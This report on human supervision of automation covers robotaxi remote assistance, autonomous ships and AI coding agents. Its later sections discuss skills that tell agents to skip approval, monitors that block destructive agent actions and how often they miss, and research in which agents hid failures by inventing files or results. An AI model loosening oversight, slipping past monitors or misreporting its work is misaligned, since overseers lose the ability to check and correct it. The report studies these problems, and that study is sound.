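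Making failures rarer can also reduce the average time lost, even if the operator handles each failure more slowly. Suppose automation fails in 1 job out of 100, and the operator's slow response then adds 200 minutes. The average loss is 2 minutes a job. If engineers reduce the failures to 1 in 1,000, but lack of practice doubles the delay to 400 minutes, the average loss still falls to 0.4 minutes. More reliable automation does more harm than good only if the operator's lack of practice turns a delay into a disaster. If the slow response leads to the loss of an installation, and that loss is equivalent to 20,000 minutes of delay, the average loss rises to 20 minutes a job, even at the lower failure rate.

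The time available to respond to a failure matters at least as much. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was acceptable if the operator had several minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She thought engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

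Operators can practise handling failures that are rare but known. A trainer can simulate a fault the trainee has never met and repeat it until the response is automatic. Trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies by having people solve unfamiliar problems with the information they have. She thought it odd to train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures did not cover a situation.

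No experiment here tests that advice against a fault that was also new to the experimenters, and it is hard to see how one could. Her argument does imply that the need for practice grows as the automation improves. If a valve vehicle jams every week, its operators get practice as part of their work, but if it jams every five years, the company has to pay to train them.

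## How many machines one person can supervise

In most of these experiments, each operator watched one automated system. A company that pays someone to supervise a machine that rarely needs help will soon want that person to supervise several. The supervisor must then divide their attention among the machines.

### How often to look

Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, considered a single supervisor and a single process. At each look, the supervisor resets the controls using the best information they have, then leaves the process alone until the next look. Looking costs something, such as the time it takes or the other work it interrupts. But the information ages between looks, so the settings suit the process less and less well. Sheridan's procedure finds the interval that best balances the two. In outline:

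net value per minute = average payoff per minute from the best setting, held for the whole interval − (cost of one look ÷ length of the interval)

The payoff is harder to calculate, because the supervisor has to choose the interval before knowing what the next look will show. For each reading the supervisor might get, the procedure finds the setting with the highest expected payoff. It then averages these payoffs, weighting each by how likely its reading is. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis, because it estimates the value of information before anyone has it.

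A simple example with invented figures shows the balance. Suppose each look at an undersea vehicle carries a penalty of 2 units. The settings are perfect just after a look, and then the rate of loss from outdated settings rises by 0.04 units a minute every minute. After ten minutes, the vehicle is losing 0.4 units a minute, so the average loss over that period is 0.2 units a minute.

| Minutes between looks | Cost of looking, per minute | Loss from old information, per minute | Total |
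|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Under these assumptions, the best interval is √(2 × loss from one look ÷ rate at which the loss between looks grows), or √(4 ÷ 0.04) = 10 minutes. If conditions worsen and the loss between looks grows four times as fast, the best interval halves to 5 minutes. An interval that is wrong by a factor of two raises the total loss by only 25 percent, so a rough guess is often good enough.

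In practice, the loss would eventually level off, because even when the last reading is too old to be useful, the supervisor can still choose the setting that does best on average. If the penalty for a look is larger than any loss it could prevent, the supervisor should stop looking.

Sheridan and W. B. Rouse compared people with the best possible strategy in a related task. Their subjects predicted a randomly wandering signal and chose how far ahead to predict. They tended to avoid long intervals even when long ones would have given the best results. This task differs somewhat from supervising a machine, but McCandlish's operators also checked the picture more than they needed to when they distrusted the routines. An extra look at one machine wastes a little time, and when there are several machines it also delays a look at another, so extra looks do more harm as the number of machines grows.

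### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The sampling model suits machines that drift off course without alerting the supervisor. Many machines can instead stop and signal for help, and the supervisor has to keep up with the requests. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed measures for this kind of supervision of robots.

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long it then needs a person before it can work alone again. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without their performance falling below a set standard, and the basic estimate is:

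fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If each vehicle works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the operator can help nine other vehicles while the first one is working, for a total of 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 vehicles.

Neglect time depends on how well the machine must perform as well as on the machine itself. A survey vehicle that may stray 10 metres from its track can go longer without attention than the same vehicle when it may stray only 1 metre. A company can therefore increase the number of vehicles one operator can supervise just by accepting less accurate work.

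The estimate of ten is also an upper limit, because it assumes that each vehicle needs help exactly when the operator has finished with the previous one, leaving the operator no spare time. Suppose the times instead vary randomly around the same averages, following exponential distributions, as in the standard queueing model of a mechanic looking after several machines. With ten vehicles, a vehicle that needs help then waits about 2 minutes on average for the operator. An average of 7.5 vehicles are working at any time, compared with nine in the ideal case. The operator is still idle 17 percent of the time, because sometimes several vehicles need help at once and sometimes none do.

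The operator may also need time to work out what a vehicle has been doing and why it stopped. This is a small version of the out-of-the-loop problem, and it comes back with every switch between vehicles. If it takes 30 seconds, each interaction effectively lasts a minute and a half. The following table shows how many vehicles one person can supervise if the average wait must not exceed 1 minute:

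| Assumptions | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced requests, no time to regain awareness | 10 |
| Evenly spaced requests, 30 seconds to regain awareness | 7 |
| Random requests, no time to regain awareness | 7 |
| Random requests, 30 seconds to regain awareness | 4 |

So the same vehicles with the same neglect time could justify a staff ratio of either ten to one or four to one. The lower figure allows for problems that coincide by chance, but it still assumes that trouble with one vehicle doesn't make trouble with another more likely.

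### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

In a 2004 experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had each operator supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles. New targets appeared every four minutes in the slower version and every two minutes in the faster one. The operators planned and supervised but did not steer the missiles manually.

Operators supervising 16 missiles performed significantly worse, and were less aware of the situation, than those supervising 8 or 12. They were also already spending all the time they could on the task. Cummings and colleagues cite a similar limit from air traffic control studies in which people gave high-level instructions to aircraft that otherwise flew themselves. Performance in those studies fell significantly beyond 16 aircraft. They warn that these results are narrow in scope.

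The fall in performance appeared at both speeds, which the fan-out formula doesn't predict. If targets arrive twice as often, neglect time should shrink, and so should the number of missiles an operator can manage. The experiment varied the number of missiles in steps of four, so it could have missed a shift from, say, 15 to 13. The operators may also have been limited by how many missiles they could keep track of, as well as by time. In that case, a machine that almost never needs help would still take up some of its supervisor's attention.

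### Remote driving and remote assistance

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have made the number of machines per person commercially important. The companies that run them distinguish two remote jobs. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle, which is teleoperation under direct manual control. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path, while the vehicle stays in control and determines whether and how to follow the advice.

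A remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time, so fan-out is 1 while they are driving. A remote assistant who needs ten seconds to confirm that a road is closed can help many vehicles in an hour. Remote driving is also much more sensitive to transmission delay than remote assistance. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour (16 km/h) and about 4 metres at 30 miles an hour.

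Remote assistance doesn't fit the 1978 definition of supervisory control neatly. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, says its assistants do not monitor vehicles. They wait in a pool, answer a request from one vehicle, and return to the pool. They give instructions, which the vehicle can reject. This saves a great deal of human attention but relies on the vehicle to detect when it needs help.

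### What the operators disclose

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice. The other six said much the same about ordinary operation, but two described exceptions. Tesla said its staff may drive a vehicle directly at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo said specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but that they had never done this outside training.

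The table combines the companies' letters with delay figures that they gave Markey's staff. All of it is the companies' own account.

| Company | Location of remote staff | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | Not given in its letter; 333 milliseconds at worst |
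| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to staff, 80 in the other direction |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo for using overseas assistants, because the delay is longer and because these assistants need a Philippine driver's licence but not an American one. The concern about delay is weak for remote assistance. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the assistant's thinking time, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. Delay would matter more for Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars, but Tesla gave no figure. The concern about licences is more serious, since an assistant may have to interpret a local sign or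 signal. Waymo replied that it trains its overseas staff in local road rules.

No company disclosed how often its vehicles receive help. May Mobility said that companies measure this differently and the numbers could mislead. Waymo said that its figures and its ratio of staff to vehicles were confidential, but that its cars resolve the vast majority of their own requests for help before an assistant answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. These percentages show a change in why its vehicles needed help, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

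Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time, 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles for each assistant, though some will be charging or parked. If an answer takes 10 seconds, the fan-out formula requires each vehicle to go at least 42 × 10 seconds, or 7 minutes, between requests that need a person. With 70 assistants always on duty, each ride can get at most about 106 seconds of attention on average. Both figures seem manageable if the cars seldom need help, but nobody outside the company can check how often they do.

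The companies also say that if the link fails, their vehicles are supposed to keep driving themselves until they can stop somewhere safe, such as a hard shoulder. If assistants are too busy, Zoox says it will bring in more of them, move sessions to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The last is the most direct remedy because it leaves fewer vehicles that might need help, but clearing those already on the road takes time.

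All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. The Markey report cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A vehicle can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is less able to reject a wrong answer about what its sensors are detecting, because it requests that help when its software can't interpret the scene confidently.

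### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as one where everyone must stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars also sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

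The cars kept working at first, but The Voice of San Francisco reports that requests built up towards evening as cars reached more and more dark junctions. Assistants fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service shortly before 6 p.m.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area during the worst of the outage. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reports this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and one car could stop several times. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. In the other cases, about 60, people had to retrieve the car.

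A stopped car can endanger people elsewhere in the city, even if it eventually drives on. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The companies describe stopping as the safe response to doubt, and it usually does protect the passengers.

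The cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff might have to free certain cars before others could move, which is hard if the system treats each request as independent. An assistant who answers the first request in the queue might be helping a car that other cars still block.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure". That seems right for the individual cars, since each followed a cautious rule. But the rule was also part of the design, and it meant that one power cut could send thousands of questions to the same small group of people.

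Tesla argued afterwards that its American staff made its service more reliable. But Tesla's California service also had human drivers in the cars (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*), so the comparison reveals little about remote staff. Waymo's product director told the city's supervisors that the location of its assistants had made no difference. This is a company claim, but the numbers support it, because the delays that mattered lasted minutes and transmission from the Philippines adds only a tenth of a second.

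Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars contact human assistants less often. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars need not contact an assistant at each dark junction. On the ten-level scale, this moves the decision from close to level 5, where a person approves it, towards level 7, where the computer acts and reports. This is probably better than hiring more assistants, but it gives up whatever protection their checks provided. Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car not to go.

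From July 2026, a California law required operators to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The rule would have helped the dispatcher on hold, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an answer. Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, said in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) that the blackout showed a need to regulate remote assistance itself. Markey's office announced a bill that would cover the assistants' location and qualifications, transmission delay, and reporting.

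### Ships without a crew on board

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, faces the same problem with slower vehicles. When it began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018, it used four degrees of autonomy:

1. The crew are on board and run the ship with automated systems and decision support.
2. People control the ship from another location, with a crew on board who can take over.
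3. People control the ship from another location, with no crew on board.
4. The ship's own system makes the decisions.

Like the ten-level scale, this list combines several things. The second and third degrees differ in who is on board, not in how much the computer decides. A ship at either degree might need constant steering from the shore or only one instruction a day, and that would determine how many ships one person could supervise.

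In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026).

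A ship in open water may go for hours without needing anyone, so the fan-out formula would give a high number of ships per person. But ships need more attention near ports and in bad weather, and a storm can affect every ship in an area. A ship without power also drifts, so stopping when in doubt is less useful than it is for a car. A master ashore responsible for ten ships could have ample time on most days but too little when several were in danger.

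### An average ratio and a bad hour

A hypothetical robotaxi company shows how an average can mislead. It has 1,000 vehicles on the road and 25 assistants, or 40 vehicles per assistant. In an ordinary hour, each vehicle asks for help once, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The requests take up 500 of the assistants' 1,500 available minutes, so the assistants are busy a third of the time and vehicles seldom wait.

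Then the power fails in a district where 300 of the vehicles are driving, and each of these now needs help after every 3 minutes of driving. The other 700 still need 350 minutes of help an hour, which leaves 1,150 minutes for the 300, enough for 2,300 answers. Each of the 300 gets an answer about every 8 minutes, so it drives for 3 minutes and then stops for nearly 5, probably at a junction.

The ratio is 40 to 1 in both hours. To answer every request promptly in the second hour, the company would need at least 49 assistants instead of 25, and most of them would be idle in an ordinary hour. If it could instead send the 300 vehicles instructions for handling dark signals, so that each requested help only once every half hour, the 25 assistants could easily keep up.

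Sharing a pool of assistants normally makes a large fleet easier to staff than a small one, because vehicles that run into trouble independently rarely all need help at once. Many can need help at once when the same problem affects them all, such as a power cut, a flood, a faulty software update or a failed phone network. Vehicles from one company also run much the same software, so a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse the rest. Data from ordinary traffic provide little evidence about these surges in demand, and a few hours of them would barely change a yearly average of requests per mile.

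A cap of 40 vehicles per assistant would therefore not have prevented the jam. A limit on how long a vehicle may block a road while waiting for help would address the harm more directly, especially if companies had to show they could meet it when a large share of the fleet needed help at once.

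## Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Researchers studying how people supervise agents have looked most closely at coding agents. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, chooses an approach, runs commands and changes the code. It may stop to ask a question or get approval. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

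Most of the 1978 definition of supervisory control fits this arrangement. The agent decides and acts on its own for a limited period, while the developer monitors it and intermittently redirects it or takes over. Sheridan's rule of automating what people understand and can predict fits less well, because people now give agents tasks whose steps nobody has worked out in advance.

### Five functions become seven stages

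In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) examined how well the supervisor's five functions describe work with coding agents. They observed 19 developers with 3 to 26 years' experience. Each brought a task from an ongoing project and worked on it for about 40 minutes with their usual agent, thinking aloud. The researchers then showed them Sheridan's five functions and asked them to draw a diagram of their own supervision, which didn't have to follow his. The researchers drafted a framework from the first eight sessions and revised it as they compared it with the other eleven.

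| Sheridan's function | What the developers did | Stage in the new framework |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Wrote down goals, limits and tests of success, often with an AI system's help | Plan |
| Instruct | Gave the agent the plan itself, and wrote further instructions only to correct it | Plan at first, Teach afterwards |
| Monitor | Watched the agent work, left it alone for a while, and checked the finished result | Monitor, Wait and Review |
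| Intervene | Told the agent what to correct, or corrected the code by hand | Teach and Manual Fix |
| Learn | Recorded lessons in files that guide the agent on later tasks | Update Assets, which is optional |

Planning and instructing merge because people instruct agents in ordinary language. A SUPERMAN operator who had decided to remove a nut still had to record positions and enter commands. One developer in the study found that "the planning itself was the teaching". Combining the two saves work, but entering commands one by one forced the SUPERMAN operator to decide on each step. A written plan leaves gaps, which the agent fills by guessing. Another developer said these guesses became visible only at the review.

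A SUPERMAN operator could see whether the nut had come off, but a finished program can pass its tests and still do something its owner didn't want, which helps to explain why review became a separate stage. Waiting is less new. In his 1970 model of how often a supervisor should look, Sheridan already assumed that the supervisor would leave the process alone between looks. While they waited, the developers started other agents, did other work or watched videos.

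Saving lessons for later also has a precedent in SUPERMAN, whose operator could store a sequence of commands such as NUT-OFF and run it again. NUT-OFF ran the same commands each time, but an agent's response to a written instruction also depends on everything else it has read. Some developers therefore turned repeated corrections into small programs that run automatically at fixed points, whatever the agent decides.

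Park and colleagues then applied their framework to 102 discussion threads on Reddit. Developers described putting more effort into planning so they would have less to correct, and handing some monitoring and review to other agents. In the first 30 threads, the researchers collected 366 quotations about review and 73 about monitoring. These counts don't show how developers divide their time, because people may have more to say about reviewing.

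Park and colleagues acknowledge that seeing Sheridan's functions first may have influenced the diagrams. Developers' departures from his scheme are therefore better evidence than their agreement with it. The study also didn't measure whether any of these practices led to better code.

### Levels named after the user

A designer can decide in advance how much the user will take part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

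| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request | Full control |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan and divide the tasks | Can edit or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
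| 4 | Approver | The agent makes the choices, and stops for passwords or to confirm the report's format | Can approve or reject at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone | Can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

Designers can use this scheme to determine which controls to build, such as a way to take over at level 2 and a pause button at level 3. The scheme also includes joint work, such as a user writing half of a report while the agent writes the other half. The ten-level scale can't describe this because it assigns each action to either the person or the computer. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can work at a low level if its designers make it consult the user before each action.

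Their proposed test partly undoes this separation. The tester starts with as little help as possible and adds more until the agent succeeds. The amount of help needed sets the agent's level. An agent that is free to act without supervision but needs help to succeed would therefore get a low rating.

The scheme also loses the distinction between approval and a veto. A user who has 60 seconds to stop an action isn't an approver, but has more control than an observer, who can only shut everything down. The scheme also merges levels 7, 8 and 9 of the older scale, which differ in what the computer reports, because the user is an observer in all three.

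Neither a single role nor a single level of automation describes a whole task well. An approver signs off on only the consequential actions, so the same agent might be at level 5 of the ten-level scale when deleting a database and level 7 when reading a file. Park's developers changed roles within an hour, sometimes planning with the agent, then leaving it to run, then fixing the code by hand. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so their level 2 could describe two programs collaborating with no person watching.

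The user's role also doesn't show how much damage the agent could do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) records the level and then scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve other scales, including whether people can undo its actions, how many people an error would affect, and what the agent has authority to do. One score of 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so an agent with full power to make payments is high-risk even if its user works closely with it. The rule is cautious, but it makes the top tier easy to reach. An otherwise harmless assistant that remembers its user would also be in that tier, because long-term memory scores 3.

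### Instructions that loosen or tighten oversight

The person who installs an agent may not be the only one who decides when it asks for approval. Developers share "skills", packages of reusable instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. Whoever writes a skill can include an instruction to wait for approval or to go ahead without it.

Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million different English-language skills from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They split the skills into short pieces and used 36 search patterns to find 1.37 million passages that might concern oversight. Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 of these, and a language model independently labelled 1,000 of the same ones. On the final 400, the two agreed well about whether a passage loosened oversight, tightened it or did neither. Cohen's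 kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then trained a classifier to label the rest.

An estimated 13.3% of the passages loosened oversight and 36.4% tightened it. About 70% of the loosening instructions applied in all circumstances, not just in a safe setting such as an automated test. The classifier detected at least one loosening instruction in 5.8% of the skills (about 88,000) and at least one tightening instruction in 16.9%.

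The tightening instructions don't necessarily offset the loosening ones, because the two may be in different skills. Compared with similar skills, those that run system commands, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction but were no more likely to contain a tightening one. Sanko and Tian think most skill authors only wanted to avoid interruptions. But someone who loads such a skill may expect to be an approver, even though its author has made them an observer for certain actions.

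The true number of skills that loosen oversight is probably higher than these figures, because the search patterns caught only about a third of the loosening instructions in a small check, with a margin of error from 14% to 75%. The study examined the instructions in skills and didn't test whether agents follow them. Some approval requests are built into the agent's software, so a skill can't remove them simply by including an instruction not to ask.

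### How often people approve and interrupt

Users often give up the checks that remain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single commands. But the two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a person may reject a sound plan just to change a detail.

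In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the automated check that did better in the same experiment. Low stakes don't explain the fall during a session, because the stakes never changed. Fatigue or habit might explain it, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

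Experience changes how people supervise AI agents. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, writes that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study. A turn here is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

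Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as approving fewer steps but stepping in when something looks unusual. That may be right, but the figures don't prove it. Users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have rejected when asked to approve it. An agent that runs without approvals also does more in each turn, so interruptions per action could have fallen.

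On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but like a robotaxi's requests for help, they depend on the machine detecting its own uncertainty.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build and deploy agents damages the human oversight it relies on. Their argument extends Bainbridge's and has roughly five premises. The evidence they cite for each comes partly from agents and partly from older automation or chatbots:

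| Premise | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents can do costly or irreversible things that testing can't fully anticipate, so people must oversee them while they work | Cases of agents deleting files or leaking data | Not needed |
| 2. Good oversight takes attention, expertise and an up-to-date picture of the work | Studies of what developers have to keep track of | Decades of research on situation awareness |
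| 3. Current agents make this hard, with too much output and too many approval requests | Developers' own accounts, and a study in which experienced developers trusted the agent's plan to show what it would do | Experiments in which people accepted wrong advice from a computer |
| 4. Long use of automation weakens attention and skill | Mostly developers' own accounts | Studies of lost skills in other work, and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model |
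| 5. If developers train agents on users' approval, careless approvals will teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve | None observed directly | Studies showing that people prefer chatbots that agree with them |

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that developers should take the needs of the person in charge as seriously as the agent's abilities.

The third premise is well supported, and Anthropic's experiment strengthens it. The fourth is the weak point, because a refusal rate that falls within one session may recover after a night's rest, so the fall doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months and test them on work without an agent. Such a study is worth doing because people who use an agent for 20 hours a week have far more exposure than a student in an hour-long experiment,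 but we can't infer its result from that difference. The fifth premise describes something that could happen, and its likelihood depends on how much developers rely on approval when they train agents.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't rule it out. Many developers in Park's study had already adapted by planning more carefully and automating some of their checks.

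Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would not be enough to solve the problem, because tired people don't read them closely. They therefore also recommend measures that don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at that moment, such as rotating reviewers or planting known errors to see whether anyone catches them. They admit that recording how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to rate staff.

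### How an agent differs from a remote arm

Four differences might limit how much the research on teleoperators can tell us about agents.

**Interpreting the goal.** The operator of NUT-OFF knew what its commands would do, whereas an AI agent has to work out what a request means. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Brooks and Sheridan had already considered commands such as "open the valve", which leave the steps to the computer, but someone had to program those steps, so a person could find out beforehand what the command would do. An agent's supervisor has to check which task the agent chose as well as how well it did it. This difference is smaller when the request is exact.

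**Agents can work faster than people can read.** Suppose an agent changes 1,000 lines of code in 10 minutes, and a developer can check 500 lines an hour. Reading everything takes 2 hours, so the fan-out formula gives 10 ÷ 120 + 1, or about 1.1 agents per person. That one agent is idle most of the time while the developer reads. When several agents work together, their messages to one another add to the reading.

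Tani's computer already corrected the arm 20 times a second, and nobody had to review each correction because the operator could see where the pen was. Speed becomes a problem when the result is as hard to check as the steps that led to it. A developer can test a button by pressing it, but may find a subtle security flaw only by reading the code. For work like that, developers can use a version of move-and-wait, in which the agent completes a small piece and stops until someone has checked it.

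**Actions that nobody can undo.** This is the weakest of the four differences. An undersea vehicle that cuts a line can't rejoin it, while developers can usually reverse an agent's edits because their tools keep earlier versions. But some of an agent's actions are permanent, such as sending confidential data to an outsider, and these can look just like routine ones. For example, the command that uploads code to a private destination may be almost the same as one that leaks it to a public destination. An operator can see that the arm is holding a cutter, but a developer may have to look up the destination to recognise the danger.

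**Unreliable reports.** An agent writes its own account of what it did, and this account can be wrong in ways that are hard to anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or giving results they had no evidence for. They also cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not always reflect what had produced its actions. A remote arm can give a false impression of success too. NUT-OFF, for example, ended normally if the gripper slipped off the nut, but that error came from a force sensor with a known weakness.

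This difference matters most because supervisors often rely on reports to keep up with work too long to read. A fluent summary may leave a supervisor confident but misinformed. The remedy is to check the summary against something the agent didn't write, such as the system's own record of commands or a test the developer prepared beforehand.

### Using a program to watch the agent

A program may be able to check every action when people can't. In Sheridan's sampling model, the effort each look takes limits how often the supervisor should look. An automated monitor reduces that effort so much that it can check every risky action. In August 2026 Anthropic began making such a monitor the default in Claude Code. It blocks actions that appear destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and the agent then usually tries a safer approach. Cursor, which makes another coding tool,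 reports that its automated review interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It allowed the other 116, and the human testers refused only 6 of those. A person approving requests in the usual way would therefore have caught about 5% of the commands the monitor missed.

The monitor did slightly worse on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which agents had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that the monitor is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully. It still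 advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

The monitor does most of the checking, but people still have to decide what it checks for. Sanko and Tian tested security scanners that check skills for malicious content. The best scanner found 46% of the instructions that loosened oversight, and only 27% of its warnings were correct. When they instead asked the language model behind that scanner about oversight, it found 61%, and 71% of its warnings were correct. People also have to specify which systems the agent may treat as trusted and which actions it must never take, and state permissions clearly enough that the monitor doesn't have to guess.

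People must also deal with the cases that the monitor can't resolve. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This is a takeover, and the user may have been doing something else, so the agent needs to show what it was trying to do and what the monitor blocked. Otherwise the user has to reconstruct the whole session.

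Finally, someone has to check the monitor, and planting imitation dangerous actions in a test environment reveals its misses much faster than reading a random sample of its decisions. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the monitor misses 17% of the dangerous ones, so one or two get through each day. A person who reads a random 100 of the allowed actions has less than a 2% chance of finding one. If 100 imitation dangerous actions were planted, about 17 should get through. But planted tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of, so people still have to investigate any real harm that the monitor let through and add similar cases to the tests.

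## Human oversight as a legal duty

Developers can mostly decide how closely to watch a coding agent. In other areas, such as welfare payments and weapons, governments have begun to require human oversight, meaning that people can understand, check, correct and stop an automated system.

### What "in the loop" leaves open

Discussions of these rules often use three phrases:

- A person is *in the loop* if the system can't act until that person decides.
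- A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in.
- People are *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody is in a position to step in.

On the ten-level scale, the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" falls between level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the person vetoes. Being out of the loop in this sense differs from the out-of-the-loop problem, which is a loss of awareness and skill that can affect even a person whose approval the system needs.

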